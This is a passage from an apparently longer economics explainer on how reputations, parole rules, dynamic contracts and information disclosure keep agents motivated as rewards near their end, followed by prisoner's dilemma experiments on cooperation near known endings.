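| Board's standard 0.9 | 1/21, or 5% | 20% | 33 |
| Reformed share 0.6 | all | 100% | 100 |

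If the state abolishes release, r is zero whatever a prisoner does, so no self-interested prisoner gives up 2 to behave. The same happens if release is worth less than 2, perhaps because only a few days of the sentence remain, since even certain release would not make up for the 2 given up. In this second case, only reformed prisoners keep the rules, so the board can release all 30 of them without making a mistake. The board learns most from good conduct when the reward is too small to make self-interested prisoners behave.

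Doubling the value of release to 20 doesn't improve conduct. In the simple condition for good conduct, the chance of the reward was fixed, so a larger reward could make up for doubt. Here, a larger reward tempts more self-interested prisoners to behave, which makes clean records less convincing, so the board grants fewer releases. The chance of release falls to 0.1, and the stake is again 0.1 × 20 = 2.

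A stricter board applies a standard of 0.9, perhaps because it loses nine times as much from a wrong release as it gains from a right one. Then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7s) = 0.9, which gives 0.63s = 0.03, so s = 1/21, or about 5 percent. The stricter standard reduces the number of imitators until a clean record is convincing enough for the board. The chance of release stays at 0.2 because it depends only on what prisoners give up by behaving well and what they gain from release.

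If 60 percent of prisoners have reformed, the board believes that a prisoner with a clean record has a 0.6 chance of being reformed, even when everyone behaves. This is above the board's standard of 0.5, so it releases every prisoner with a clean record. All the self-interested prisoners therefore behave, because they gain 10 from release and lose only 2 by behaving. The board releases all 100 prisoners, 40 of them unreformed. When the reformed share is below 0.5, the proportion of all prisoners who behave is the reformed share divided by the board's standard. In the original model this is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.

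### What the parole model assumes

The model assumes that the board sees all misconduct. Suppose instead that the prison detects only half of it, and that all 70 self-interested prisoners break the rules. Then 35 of them keep clean records, as do the 30 reformed prisoners. The probability that a prisoner with a clean record is reformed is 30/65, or 46 percent, which is too low for release. It would be even lower if some of the 70 behaved. So the board releases nobody, and no self-interested prisoner behaves. Poor detection can therefore make release impossible to earn even though the law still allows it.

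The model also assumes that behaving has the same cost for all self-interested prisoners, which leaves them exactly indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, so they choose at random with set probabilities. Assuming that costs differ, as in Milgrom and Roberts, is more natural. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 3, the 3/7 of self-interested prisoners with costs below about 1.86 behave and the others don't, without any of them choosing at random. The board then releases about 19 percent of prisoners with clean records.

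The model also assumes that the board judges each case when it comes up and can't commit to a rule beforehand. If it could credibly promise to release 21 percent of prisoners with clean records, all 70 self-interested prisoners would behave, because that chance of release would be worth 2.1 to them and they would give up only 2 by behaving. But about 15 of the 21 prisoners released would then be unreformed, compared with 6 unreformed prisoners released in the original model. A board that cares only about whom it releases would therefore want to break the promise once the prisoners had behaved, though a prison governor who cares about order might want it kept.

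Finally, the model has only one period of conduct before the hearing. Suppose there are two, that behaving well in each lowers a prisoner's payoff by 1, and that one lapse in either rules out release. A self-interested prisoner who intends to misbehave at some point should do it in the first period, since behaving well then would lower his payoff by 1 and gain him nothing. Those who behave well in the first period have to give up only 1 more for an expected reward of 2, so they behave well in the second too.

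Ben, by contrast, receives his reward gradually, through Anna's cooperation in each round, so he has less to lose as the rounds run out. The prisoner loses his reason to behave only when he is released. Of the 12 prisoners the board releases, 6 are self-interested and behaved well only to get out. In the model, they have no reason to continue unless the state can revoke their release.

### After a lapse

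In these models, one lapse can destroy a reputation, and a prisoner who breaks the rules forfeits his release. Similarly, the firm in Milgrom and Roberts's model never fights again after accepting a competitor. Everyone then knows that it is not committed to fighting, so another price war would cost it money without keeping anyone out.

Kreps and Wilson admit that their assumptions make a reputation unusually easy to destroy, and that this is partly why it is so valuable. A prisoner who knows he will lose his chance of parole if he fights even once has a very strong reason not to fight. Once he has fought, on this account, he no longer has any reason to avoid fighting again.

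A lapse is less damaging if reformed prisoners also break rules sometimes. Suppose the board thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a prisoner has reformed, and that in any month a reformed prisoner breaks a rule with probability 0.1 and a self-interested one with probability 0.5. One violation lowers the board's belief to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 17 percent. Three clean months bring it back to 54 percent. If the hearing is at least three months away, the prisoner can recover, so he still has a reason to behave.

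### When a good reputation is settled

Incentives can also fade when an agent's reputation is so well established that others learn little from what he does next. Holmstrom (1999) studied this in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, using a model of a manager who gets no bonus. His output each year is his ability plus his effort plus luck. Nobody knows his ability at first, including him. Employers see his output, revise their estimate of his ability, and pay him in advance what they expect him to produce. He works hard this year because higher output raises the estimate and therefore his later wages.

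In equilibrium the manager doesn't fool anyone, since employers know how hard someone in his position will work and allow for it. But if he worked less than they expected, they would think he was less able. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

Suppose luck varies as much from year to year as ability varies between managers. An extra unit of output in the first year then raises the manager's wage by 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth. An extra unit in the tenth year raises the wage by only 1/11 in the eleventh, because employers by then have ten years of results to average.

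*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected the formula for adding up these gains, which in one place started a year too early. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corrected formula gives a total gain from an extra unit of effort of 1.56 in the first year, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.19 in the fortieth. The unit is worth 1 to the employer, so the manager works too hard when he is young and too little later. These figures assume an endless career, and they would fall faster if he were going to retire.

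Holmstrom concluded that effort eventually goes to zero. Heinsalu showed that this holds only if even the smallest effort is unpleasant. If the manager doesn't mind the first two hours of work a day, he keeps working those two hours. Holmstrom also cites a 1981 study by Medoff and Abraham suggesting that younger workers in the same kind of job were more productive, but he calls its evidence not overwhelmingly strong.

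This seems to conflict with the parole model, where a prisoner can lose everything through one lapse, however long he has behaved. The models differ because the parole board sees his conduct directly, while employers see only a manager's results, which also depend on luck. A bad year doesn't prove that the manager was lazy or incompetent, and after thirty good years employers will probably blame bad luck.

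In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed how this can destroy a reputation. In their model, one long-lived player deals with a series of partners, each for a single round. He may be a committed type who always works hard, or he may be self-interested, in which case he gains more in any single round by slacking. His partners see only whether the result was good or bad.

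For example, suppose that results are good 80 percent of the time after hard work and 60 percent of the time after slacking, and that partners expect a self-interested player to slack. If they start out 50 percent sure that he is committed, one bad result lowers this to 33 percent. If they start at 95 percent, it falls to 90, and if they start at 99 percent, it falls only to 98. A player with an excellent reputation can therefore slack once with little damage to it. But if he slacks every time, the bad results add up, and the belief typically falls from 99 percent to 50 percent in about 44 rounds.

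A self-interested player can't avoid this by always working hard. If his partners were certain that he would work hard whatever his type, they would learn nothing about his type from the results. A bad result then wouldn't change their opinion of him, so he would have no reason to work hard. He must therefore slack at least some of the time, and his partners keep learning from the results. In the long run they almost certainly find out that he is self-interested. This argument covers equilibria in which the players' behaviour depends only on the partners' current belief, but Cripps and colleagues prove that the conclusion holds in every Nash equilibrium of their model.

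Their theorem does not cover reputations for conduct that is already in the player's interest in a single round. Those reputations can last forever. Temporary reputations can still be valuable. Fudenberg and Levine had earlier found that a sufficiently patient player can expect, at the start of the game, to do almost as well on average as if he could bind himself to work hard. Most of the benefit comes before his partners find him out, which may take a very long time.

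A reputation can keep motivating people to behave well if their types change. When the manager's ability drifts from year to year in Holmstrom's model, old results become less relevant and employers always have something new to learn. If the latest result always accounts for half of their estimate, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.82 to the manager every year at a discount factor of 0.9. If it accounts for a tenth, the unit is worth 0.47. Both figures are below the efficient level of 1, but they don't fall towards zero over time. Cripps and colleagues likewise suggest that models of lasting reputations should include something that keeps renewing uncertainty about types.

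## How contracts keep a reward within reach, and what the agent is told

In the reputation model, the parole board judged each prisoner when his case came up, and prisoners had to work out what it would do. A promiser that sets its terms in advance has more control, because it can decide how much of the reward the agent loses for one lapse, whether he can earn any of it back, and when he hears bad news about his prospects. Economists study these choices in contract theory. They usually assume at first that the promiser will keep to its terms, and then examine when it would want to.

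### One payment at the end, or one each month

Suppose a prison governor wants six months of good conduct from a prisoner, and she can give him privileges that are worth 12 to him. She could give him all 12 after six clean months and nothing otherwise, or she could give him 2 for each clean month. Good conduct normally costs him 1.5 a month. If nothing unusual happens, he gains 12 − 9 = 3 under either scheme, so he keeps the rules under both. (Discounting would complicate the sums without changing the point.)

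In month two, someone offers him contraband, and turning it down raises the burden of good conduct that month to 4. Under the lump sum, he has to bear this 4 and then 1.5 in each of the four remaining months, a total of 10, to get 12, so he refuses the contraband. Under the monthly scheme, he would bear 4 to get 2, so he accepts it.

If the temptation is 7 instead, earning the lump sum of 12 would mean giving up 13, so he gives in under that scheme too. He then misbehaves in all four remaining months because he can't win back the 12. Under the monthly scheme, he goes back to keeping the rules in month three, when he can again earn 2 by giving up 1.5.

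| Cost of good conduct in month two | Bad months under the lump sum | Bad months under monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 |

The lump sum makes lapses less likely but more damaging. If temptations come as a surprise in month two, the lump sum produces fewer bad months only when temptations of 4 are more than four times as common as temptations of 7. The result is even worse if the prisoner sees a temptation of 7 coming, because he has no reason to behave well in month one for a reward he knows he will lose.

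Under the lump sum, the largest temptation he resists rises from 4.5 in month one to 6 in month two and 12 in month six. The scheme is therefore weakest at the start, when a lapse also leaves him with no reward to earn for the longest time.

Employers also choose between frequent small rewards and distant ones. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2007) describes a case documented by the economist Edward Lazear. The car-glass company Safelite began paying its installers for each piece of work, and productivity rose by 44 percent. Until then, only the threat of dismissal and the hope of promotion had motivated them. The case is impressive evidence for frequent small rewards, but installed windscreens are easy to count. Junior academics, whose work is much harder to measure, still get most of their motivation from distant rewards.

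### Resetting the account

After the prisoner loses the lump sum, the governor could offer him a new reward for behaving during the four remaining months. If it is worth 8, he gains 8 − 6 = 2 by doing so, and he behaves.

But a prisoner who expects this offer loses less if he lapses. If he resists a temptation of x in month two, he is left with 12 − x − 6, and if he gives in, he is left with the 2 he will gain from the new offer. He therefore resists only temptations up to 4, whereas without a second chance he would resist anything up to 6.

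| New reward for months three to six after a lapse | Largest temptation resisted in month two | Conduct after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Bad |
| 6.5 | 5.5 | Good |
| 8 | 4 | Good |
| 12 | 0 | Good |

The row for 6.5 looks like the best compromise. A second chance that is barely worth taking weakens deterrence very little and preserves four months of good conduct. Restoring the full 12 works badly because the prisoner then loses nothing by misbehaving in month two and would do so even on an ordinary day.

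With the small second chance, a prisoner working towards 6.5 in month three resists only temptations up to 2, so he may well lapse again and need a third chance. The governor may also find it hard to stay strict, because after a lapse a more generous offer protects better against the next temptation. If prisoners expect that offer, they will take the first lapse less seriously. The innocent player who would rather forgive than punish creates the same problem. Short accounting periods avoid some of the bargaining. Oregon, for example, reviews prisoners' credits every six months, so someone who loses one period's credits can start earning the next period's.

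### When the promiser sees only results

These examples assume that the governor sees every lapse. An employer or lender often sees only results, which depend partly on luck, and so has to punish some agents who did nothing wrong.

Suppose an agent's work succeeds in 80 percent of months if he makes an effort and in 50 percent if he doesn't, and effort costs him 1.5. The promiser keeps track of the agent's continuation value, which is how much he can expect from the rest of the relationship. To make effort worthwhile, this value must be at least 5 higher after a success than after a failure, because effort raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. It must also rise by 1.5 on average to repay him for the effort. Both conditions hold if each success adds 2.5 and each failure takes away 2.5.

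An agent who starts with 10 and loses 2.5 for each failure has nothing left after four failures in a row. The promiser can't take another 2.5 from him, because he can always get zero by doing nothing. The promiser can therefore no longer motivate him, and the relationship ends.

An agent's account can hit zero even if the agent works hard every month. If the relationship could otherwise go on forever, an agent who always makes an effort has a 1 in 256 chance of eventually hitting zero when starting with 10, and a 1 in 16 chance when starting with 5. Noisier results make the problem much worse. If the chance of success without effort were 70 percent instead of 50, the account would have to fall by 10.5 after each failure and rise by 4.5 after each success. An account of 10 would then be too small to motivate even one month of work.

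Sannikov's model works in this way, except that time is continuous and the agent is paid along the way. If W is the agent's continuation value, it changes over a short time dt by

r(W − u(c) + h(a))dt + rγ(a)(dX − a dt)

Here r is the interest rate, u(c) is the satisfaction the agent gets from his pay, and h(a) is his cost of making effort a. The first term tracks what the promiser owes the agent, including interest on whatever has not yet been paid. The second term gives the agent an incentive by comparing actual output, dX, with the output expected if he makes the required effort, a dt. The factor γ(a) is the smallest sensitivity to output that makes the effort worthwhile, and it rises with effort.

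When W reaches zero, the agent stops working and gets no further pay. This ending is wasteful, so the best contract is designed to avoid it. While the account is low, the agent gets no wages, so the account grows faster.

The agent also stops working when W becomes very high, because compensating a rich agent for effort, and for the risk that comes with incentives, costs the promiser more than the effort is worth. The promiser then retires him on a constant income. In Sannikov's numerical example, satisfaction is the square root of pay, so raising an agent's satisfaction from 1 to 2 takes 3 more units of money, but raising it from 9 to 10 takes 19. In this example, even an agent who starts with W near zero is more likely to retire with a high W than to have it fall to zero.

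The upper limit applies in fewer cases than the lower one. It can disappear if extra money never loses its value to the agent, and a firm may be able to promote a successful agent instead of retiring him. The lower limit can disappear only if the promiser can make the agent's life worse without bound and the agent cannot leave.

Loans can follow the same pattern, with a borrower's claim on his firm's future profits in place of the account. *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics* (Clementi and Hopenhayn, 2006) models a lender who knows less than the borrower. The best long-term contract limits how much he can borrow, and the limit loosens as his claim grows. Older and larger firms are more likely to survive in the model, which agrees with what economists observe. A young firm with a small claim is in the position of the agent with an account of 2.5, because a little bad luck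 can put it out of business.

An agent with little reward left to earn can also change his behavior before the contract ends. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) mentions an earlier model by DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi in which a manager can boost short-term profits at the risk of destroying the firm. When poor results have pushed his continuation value low enough, he takes excessive risks because he has little to lose if the firm collapses.

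### Suspension instead of dismissal

Many models assume that the relationship ends when the agent's account runs out. Grochulski and Zhang (2021), in *Termination as an Incentive Device*, show that the promiser can sometimes do better by suspending the agent instead. During a suspension the agent makes no effort and gets no pay, so what he is owed grows with interest, and the promiser again has something to take away.

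This works only if the agent could get something by leaving. Suppose he could get 10, so the promiser can't let his account fall below 10. At 5 percent interest a month, a month's suspension raises the account from 10 to 10.5, and the promiser can put the extra 0.5 at risk. If the agent could get nothing elsewhere, the account would have fallen to zero and would earn no interest during the suspension.

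An agent with better opportunities elsewhere may be more likely to keep his job after poor results, but if those opportunities are very good, he becomes too expensive to employ. The employer loses output during a suspension, so it will prefer dismissal if it can easily find someone new. Grochulski and Zhang therefore make the testable prediction that suspensions will occur mostly in mid-level skilled jobs, and dismissals in low-level jobs, where workers are easy to replace, and in top jobs, where workers have excellent alternatives.

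A suspension can also consist of dull work that needs no incentives. For example, a professor might get a heavy teaching load after a poor period of research. The more unpleasant the work, the sooner he can return to research with something to lose.

### Penalties that leave nothing to add

Penalties have the same limit as rewards. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler argued that a state should not impose its heaviest penalty for minor crimes, because it would then have no heavier penalty to deter major ones. Economists call this extra deterrence against worse crimes marginal deterrence.

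A prison can prevent a stabbing by punishing a lesser offence more lightly. Suppose a prisoner gains 3 from hitting another prisoner and 5 from stabbing him, and the heaviest penalty the prison can impose takes away 4. If both offences carry that penalty, hitting leaves him 1 worse off and stabbing leaves him 1 better off, so he stabs. If the prison cuts the penalty for hitting to 1.5, hitting leaves him 1.5 better off and stabbing still only 1, so he hits instead.

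A prisoner who would never have stabbed anyone, and whom the penalty of 4 kept from hitting, may hit someone now that the penalty is lower. Graduated penalties and monthly rewards involve the same compromise, because they allow more small lapses so that people who have already lapsed still have something to lose.

The problem is most severe when the agent is already suffering the worst penalty available. The state can then give him something to lose by offering him something better, as it does when it promises an ordinary prisoner a shorter sentence. The central argument of *Deterrence and the Optimality of Rewarding Prisoners for Good Behavior*, by the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, is that time off can be just enough to offset the burden of behaving well. He calls this burden a "psychological straightjacket" in *Rewarding good behavior of prisoners is a benefit to society* (Stanford News,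 2015).

Suppose a thief faces five years in prison. Each year there lowers his utility by 10, and keeping the rules lowers it by another 2 a year. He loses 50 if he breaks the rules for five years, and also 50 if he keeps them for four years and two months (12 × 4.17). The state can therefore take ten months off for good conduct without making the prospect of prison any less bad. If it takes off slightly more, he prefers to keep the rules.

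The state gains from the shorter stay and from the better conduct. Polinsky puts the cost of an average prisoner in Ohio at $62 a day, so a stay ten months shorter saves about $19,000. He compares that daily cost with $149 in a super-maximum security prison to show how expensive bad behaviour is. The comparison probably exaggerates the saving from better conduct, since such prisons would have expensive buildings and staffing however their prisoners behaved.

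Polinsky concludes that it is always worth offering either time off or some parole. Privileges such as extra phone calls are better than nothing under some conditions, but he ranks them last because they may require more phones and guards and do not shorten anyone's stay.

The argument is weaker if prisoners differ and the state has to offer everyone the same terms. Someone who finds it easy to keep the rules gets the ten months off without the extra burden of 2 a year, so the total burden of his prison term is about 42 instead of 50, and he is less deterred from theft. The argument also depends on thieves considering how hard it is to behave in prison before they steal. If they are as short-sighted as the evidence on young offenders suggests, time off at the end of a long sentence will do little to weaken deterrence.

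### Whether the promiser will pay

A promise can fail even if the agent does his part, because the promiser may prefer to keep the reward. Courts enforce some promises, but usually not a firm's hint that good work will lead to a bonus. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) studies agreements like this, called relational contracts, which both sides keep only because they want the relationship to continue.

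Suppose the relationship produces a surplus of 10 per period, meaning 10 more than the two sides could get apart, and that the promiser receives all of it. If it breaks a promise, the agent never works for it again. At a discount factor of 0.8, the promiser then loses

10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40

It will therefore pay a bonus of up to 40, but it would rather lose the relationship than pay 41. The agent can do this calculation too, so he ignores any promise above 40. Raising the promise beyond 40 reduces his incentive to work. With a discount factor of 0.9 the limit is 90, and with 0.5 it is 10.

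This gives the promiser a reason to pay gradually. If ten periods of work each cost the agent 5, a single payment at the end would have to exceed 50, and nobody would believe a promise that large. Ten payments of 6 are easy to believe because each is far below 40. A large accumulated reward helps the agent resist temptation, but it also tempts the promiser not to pay. The largest reward the promiser can credibly hold back may be too small to outweigh the temptations the agent faces.

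The limit also changes with the promiser's prospects. If the future surplus falls from 10 to 5 per period, the limit falls to 20, and a bonus of 30 that was credible last month is no longer credible. The agent may stop working even though he has done nothing wrong and the promiser has not broken its word. Similarly, borrowers may stop repaying a lender that seems likely to close, because they doubt that repaying will bring them another loan.

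Levin's general condition uses the two sides' combined surplus, however they divide it, because the agent can also make promises, such as accepting lower pay after a bad result. He will keep them only if the relationship is worth more to him than what he would gain by breaking them. In this example, the best and worst payments can differ by at most 40.

When only the employer can judge the agent's work, it can avoid paying a bonus it owes for good work by calling the work bad. Grochulski and Zhang point out that Levin's model needs dismissals in this case. They are needed because dismissing the agent costs the employer something too. If a bad verdict costs the employer as much as a good one, it has no reason to lie, but the two sides must sometimes end a relationship that was worth keeping.

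Some agents don't need a distant promise. Bonatti and colleagues model a project that moves towards a target through both luck and the agent's hidden effort. Both sides can see the progress. The best contract can be carried out with a single payment when the project succeeds or is abandoned, or with a series of short contracts. Each short contract pays the agent in proportion to progress, at a rate that reflects how valuable progress is at that point. The agent is then always indifferent between staying and leaving, and the promiser gains nothing by changing the terms, so neither has to trust the other for long. But the agent must be able to save and borrow on the same terms as the promiser. A worker who can't borrow through a bad month may need a different contract, and a prisoner's release can't be divided into small instalments.

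### When to tell the agent that the task is hard

An agent's belief about his chances can matter as much as the chances themselves, so a promiser might gain by hiding bad news. But a promiser who lies will be found out, and the children who waited for a second marshmallow showed how quickly people stop responding to someone who has let them down. Economists therefore mostly study cases in which the agent knows the rule for what he will be told and when. If he hears nothing, he allows for the possibility that the promiser is hiding bad news.

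*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a task whose length only the promiser knows. Suppose a manager offers a reward of 10 for finishing a project, and the agent needs a reward of at least 1 for each month of work. An easy project takes 4 months and a hard one takes 12. An agent who knew his project was hard would not start, since he would need at least 12 and the reward is only 10.

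If half of all projects are easy and the manager says nothing, the agent starts, because he would gain 6 on an easy project and lose 2 on a hard one, an average gain of 2. If he hasn't finished after four months, he realises that the project is hard. But only eight months of work remain, and the reward of 10 exceeds the remaining effort of 8, so he finishes. The manager could tell him sooner that the project is hard, but not before he has worked two months, because until then the remaining effort would exceed the reward and he would quit.

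The worker ignores the four months he has already worked when deciding whether to continue, so the manager gets him to finish a hard project he would have refused if he had known it was hard. If she told everyone the truth at the start, she would get only the easy projects done.

Silence isn't enough if most projects are hard. If only 10 in 100 are easy, an agent who hears nothing expects to lose 1.2 and doesn't start, so the manager needs to reveal some bad news immediately. Suppose she tells the agents on 60 of the 90 hard projects that their projects are hard, and they quit. The other 40 agents know that 10 of their projects are easy and 30 are hard. Their expected gain is zero, which is just enough to get them started, and all 40 finish, compared with 10 if she had told every agent whether their project was easy or hard.

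Ely and Szydlowski's best policy follows this pattern. The promiser first makes the agent optimistic enough to begin, and reveals that the task is difficult only once finishing it is within reach. The agents are not fooled on average, but they gain nothing overall, because the 10 with easy projects gain 60 in total and the 30 with hard ones lose 60. The scheme fails if the agents don't believe the manager will follow her rule. She would like to tell all 100 agents that they are among the lucky 40, and if they think she tells everyone this, none of them will start.

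### When to tell the agent that the reward is poor

*Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) considers an agent who doesn't know how much the reward is worth. In its example, a postdoctoral researcher works for the head of a laboratory, who knows better than the postdoc how much a breakthrough would help the postdoc's career. The postdoc can stop working at any time but can't start again.

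Suppose the work costs the agent 1 a month and takes ten months on average, with the same chance of finishing in any month. A good project is worth 15 to him and a poor one 5, so on average he gains 5 by finishing a good one and loses 5 by finishing a poor one. Of 100 projects, 20 are good.

The head of the laboratory could reveal some of the bad news at the start. If she warns the postdocs on 60 of the 80 poor projects, each of the other 40 postdocs has an even chance of being on a good project, which is barely enough to make them willing to work. They finish all 40 projects, including 20 poor ones.

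She could instead say nothing for a little under three months and then tell everyone the truth. All 100 postdocs start, because those with good projects will be able to finish them and those with poor ones will lose only a few months. By the time she speaks, a quarter of the projects are done, including 20 of the 80 poor ones. The remaining postdocs with poor projects quit, and those with good projects carry on.

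Both policies produce the same 20 good and 20 poor projects, but delaying the bad news gets the poor ones done sooner. Liu proves that whenever good and poor tasks take equally long, the delay is worthwhile only for a promiser who is less patient than the agent, such as a laboratory head about to come up for promotion.

The result changes if good projects tend to finish sooner. Suppose a postdoc thinks his project has a 50 percent chance of being good, and suppose good projects finish at a rate of 0.2 a month and poor ones at 0.05. If he hasn't finished after five months, his estimate falls to 32 percent, and after ten months it is 18 percent. He becomes less willing to continue, even if his project is good. The head of the laboratory can then always do better by planning to tell him later whether it is good. If she tells him when he is about to quit, he will finish a good project. A patient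 head does best by revealing the truth at random times, at a rate that makes further silence neither good nor bad news.

The postdoc has to trust her to follow the rule. Liu suggests that a contract with an outside evaluator could enforce the rule, or that she might follow it to protect her reputation. She could also choose a test whose result she can't hide. In the laboratory, she might decide when to give the postdoc a data set that will show whether the method works. Everyone can then see the outcome.

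An agent's incentive can also weaken when good news tells him that he has already secured the reward. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study an agent whose performance measure shows only success or failure. The best contract begins with a silent phase, in which he works without feedback, followed by a phase of full transparency, in which he stops as soon as he has met the standard.

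Not telling the agent whether he has met the standard gets more work out of him but makes that work more expensive. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he has already met it, more effort can help him only in the other 60 percent of cases. The reward then has to be two-thirds larger to give him the same incentive as if he knew he hadn't met it.

### Giving up before the end

An agent may rationally give up some time before the deadline, while the reward is still on offer. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) describes a contestant who needs two breakthroughs to win a prize and whose rival already has one. She stops if she hasn't made her first breakthrough by a certain time; otherwise, she works until the contest ends.

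The reason is easiest to see without the rival. Suppose research costs her 1 a month, each breakthrough takes ten months on average, and the prize is worth 30 and requires two breakthroughs. Once she has made one, each month of work is worth about 3 to her, so she continues to the last day. Before that, a breakthrough is valuable only if it leaves her enough time for another, so if she still has none about seven months before the deadline, she stops. To keep her working, an organiser would have to extend the deadline or reward the first breakthrough separately.

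In Chen and Liu's model, an agent competes against a rival who tends to procrastinate. News of her first breakthrough makes him start work earlier, which lowers her chance of winning. If the organiser keeps her progress secret from him, she never gives up earlier than she would in a public contest, and she may continue for longer. This secrecy doesn't require the organiser to hide any of her own progress from her.

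An agent can also find it hard to know what a failure means. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models an agent who can try several approaches to a problem without knowing which could work or how hard the problem is. Suppose half of all approaches are sound and half of all problems are easy. In a month, a sound approach succeeds with probability 0.8 on an easy problem and 0.2 on a hard one. If the agent tries an approach for a month and fails, the chance that it is sound falls from 50 to 33 percent, so he tries another.

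If the other approach fails too, his estimate of the chance that the problem is hard rises from 60 to 69 percent. Even a sound approach usually fails in the first month on a hard problem, so the chance that his original approach was sound rises again, to 36 percent. In Wu's model, the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Someone who knew how hard the problem was would never return to an abandoned approach.

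Bad news about difficulty makes success seem further away, which may lead the agent to give up, but it also makes earlier failures less discouraging. A promiser who wants the agent to continue may also need to raise the reward. Wu studies an investor who gives an entrepreneur a share of any eventual success. If they learned nothing about the difficulty, the investor would offer the largest share for early success. As both grow more pessimistic, the investor becomes willing to give up a larger share to keep the entrepreneur looking for new approaches. Together, these forces can produce a contract that tolerates or even rewards early failure.

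In the model by Bonatti and colleagues, the agent works harder as the project approaches its target, and the promiser abandons the project if bad luck pushes progress below a fixed level. When the promiser can't see the agent's effort, motivating the agent costs more, so the promiser asks for less effort and abandons the project sooner. It may therefore end a project that would have been worth continuing if it could see the effort.

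The promiser may also be able to pay to start over with a new approach, as when a drug company restarts a clinical trial after disappointing early results. If the new starting point is close to the target, the promiser may restart too readily, because restarting replaces effort that would be expensive to motivate. If it is far from the target, the promiser may wait too long, because most of that effort would still be needed.

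## Laboratory experiments on cooperation as the end approaches

Backward induction predicts that selfish people who know when a game will end will never cooperate. The reputation models predict that they will cooperate for most of a long game and stop near the end. Economists test these predictions by paying students to play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, where they can set the payoffs and control what each player knows about the last round. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment in 1950 with two subjects. Both cooperated some of the time, as have most of the thousands of subjects since.

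### Learning to defect earlier

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had students play 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new opponent in every game. As the students gained experience, their cooperation ended in earlier rounds. Selten and Stoecker explained this with a learning model in which each player plans when to defect first and revises the plan after each game. A player who planned to defect in round nine, but whose opponent defected in round eight, might plan to defect in round seven in the next game. In this model, cooperation ends earlier and earlier over dozens of games without anyone having to reason backward from the last round before the first move.

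James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) also used ten-round games, but as their subjects gained experience, they made their first defection in later rounds. To find out why the results conflicted, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's. Average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

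They then ran their own experiment at New York University. Subjects played 20 or 30 games with randomly chosen partners, and each game lasted either four or eight rounds. The payoffs made cooperation either easy or difficult. On a scale where each player got 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation, a lone defector in the easy version got 2 and the partner lost 1.42. In the difficult version, the defector got 4 and the partner lost 2.83.

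These games differ in how much a player must trust his partner before cooperation is worth the risk. Suppose he considers only two plans, which are to defect throughout or to cooperate until the other defects, and let p be the chance that his partner has chosen the second. In the easy eight-round game, cooperating gives him 8 if his partner does the same and −1.42 if his partner defects throughout. Defecting gives him 2 or 0. He should cooperate if

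8p − 1.42 × (1 − p) > 2p

which means that p must be above 19 percent. The same calculation for the other three games gives the middle column below. In the difficult four-round game, even a player who is certain of his partner only breaks even by cooperating, since both plans then give him 4.

| Game | Trust needed | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | Fell quickly to about 20% |
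| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

Subjects cooperated about equally often in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round one, as expected from the equal figures for trust. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, but in that case subjects should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by giving people more to gain from it.

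With practice, most subjects settled on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy. They cooperated until a planned round and then defected for the rest of the game, or defected sooner if their partner did. In games of eight rounds or more, less than half of the play in the first game fit this strategy. By the last game, more than three quarters fit it in all but one treatment. Beginners had often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and in many pairs cooperation had broken down in the first round.

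This learning can hide the unravelling. If 100 pairs play an eight-round game, 50 might at first break down in round one while the other 50 cooperate through round seven. That makes 350 cooperative rounds out of 800, or 44 percent. Later, only 10 pairs might break down in round one, but the other 90 might cooperate only through round five, making 450 cooperative rounds, or 56 percent. Average cooperation would have risen, although successful pairs would be stopping two rounds earlier.

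Similarly, in the easy eight-round game, more and more subjects cooperated in round one, but among the pairs who did, the most common breakdown point came about one round earlier with every ten games played. An experimenter who stopped after ten games and looked only at the average cooperation rate would have concluded that people were learning to cooperate.

Thirty games are too few to show whether the breakdown of cooperation would ever reach the first round, so Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, more than 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in the first round at the end of the simulation, though the rate was slowly falling. In the other three games, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. When the simulated players from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs instead, their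 first-round cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games.

Cooperation unravels slowly in the easy game because defecting very early earns less than defecting later as long as most partners still cooperate. At the end of the real sessions, the most profitable plan was still to cooperate for four or five rounds. In the difficult eight-round game, defecting from the start was the most profitable plan throughout.

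### Known, random and private endings

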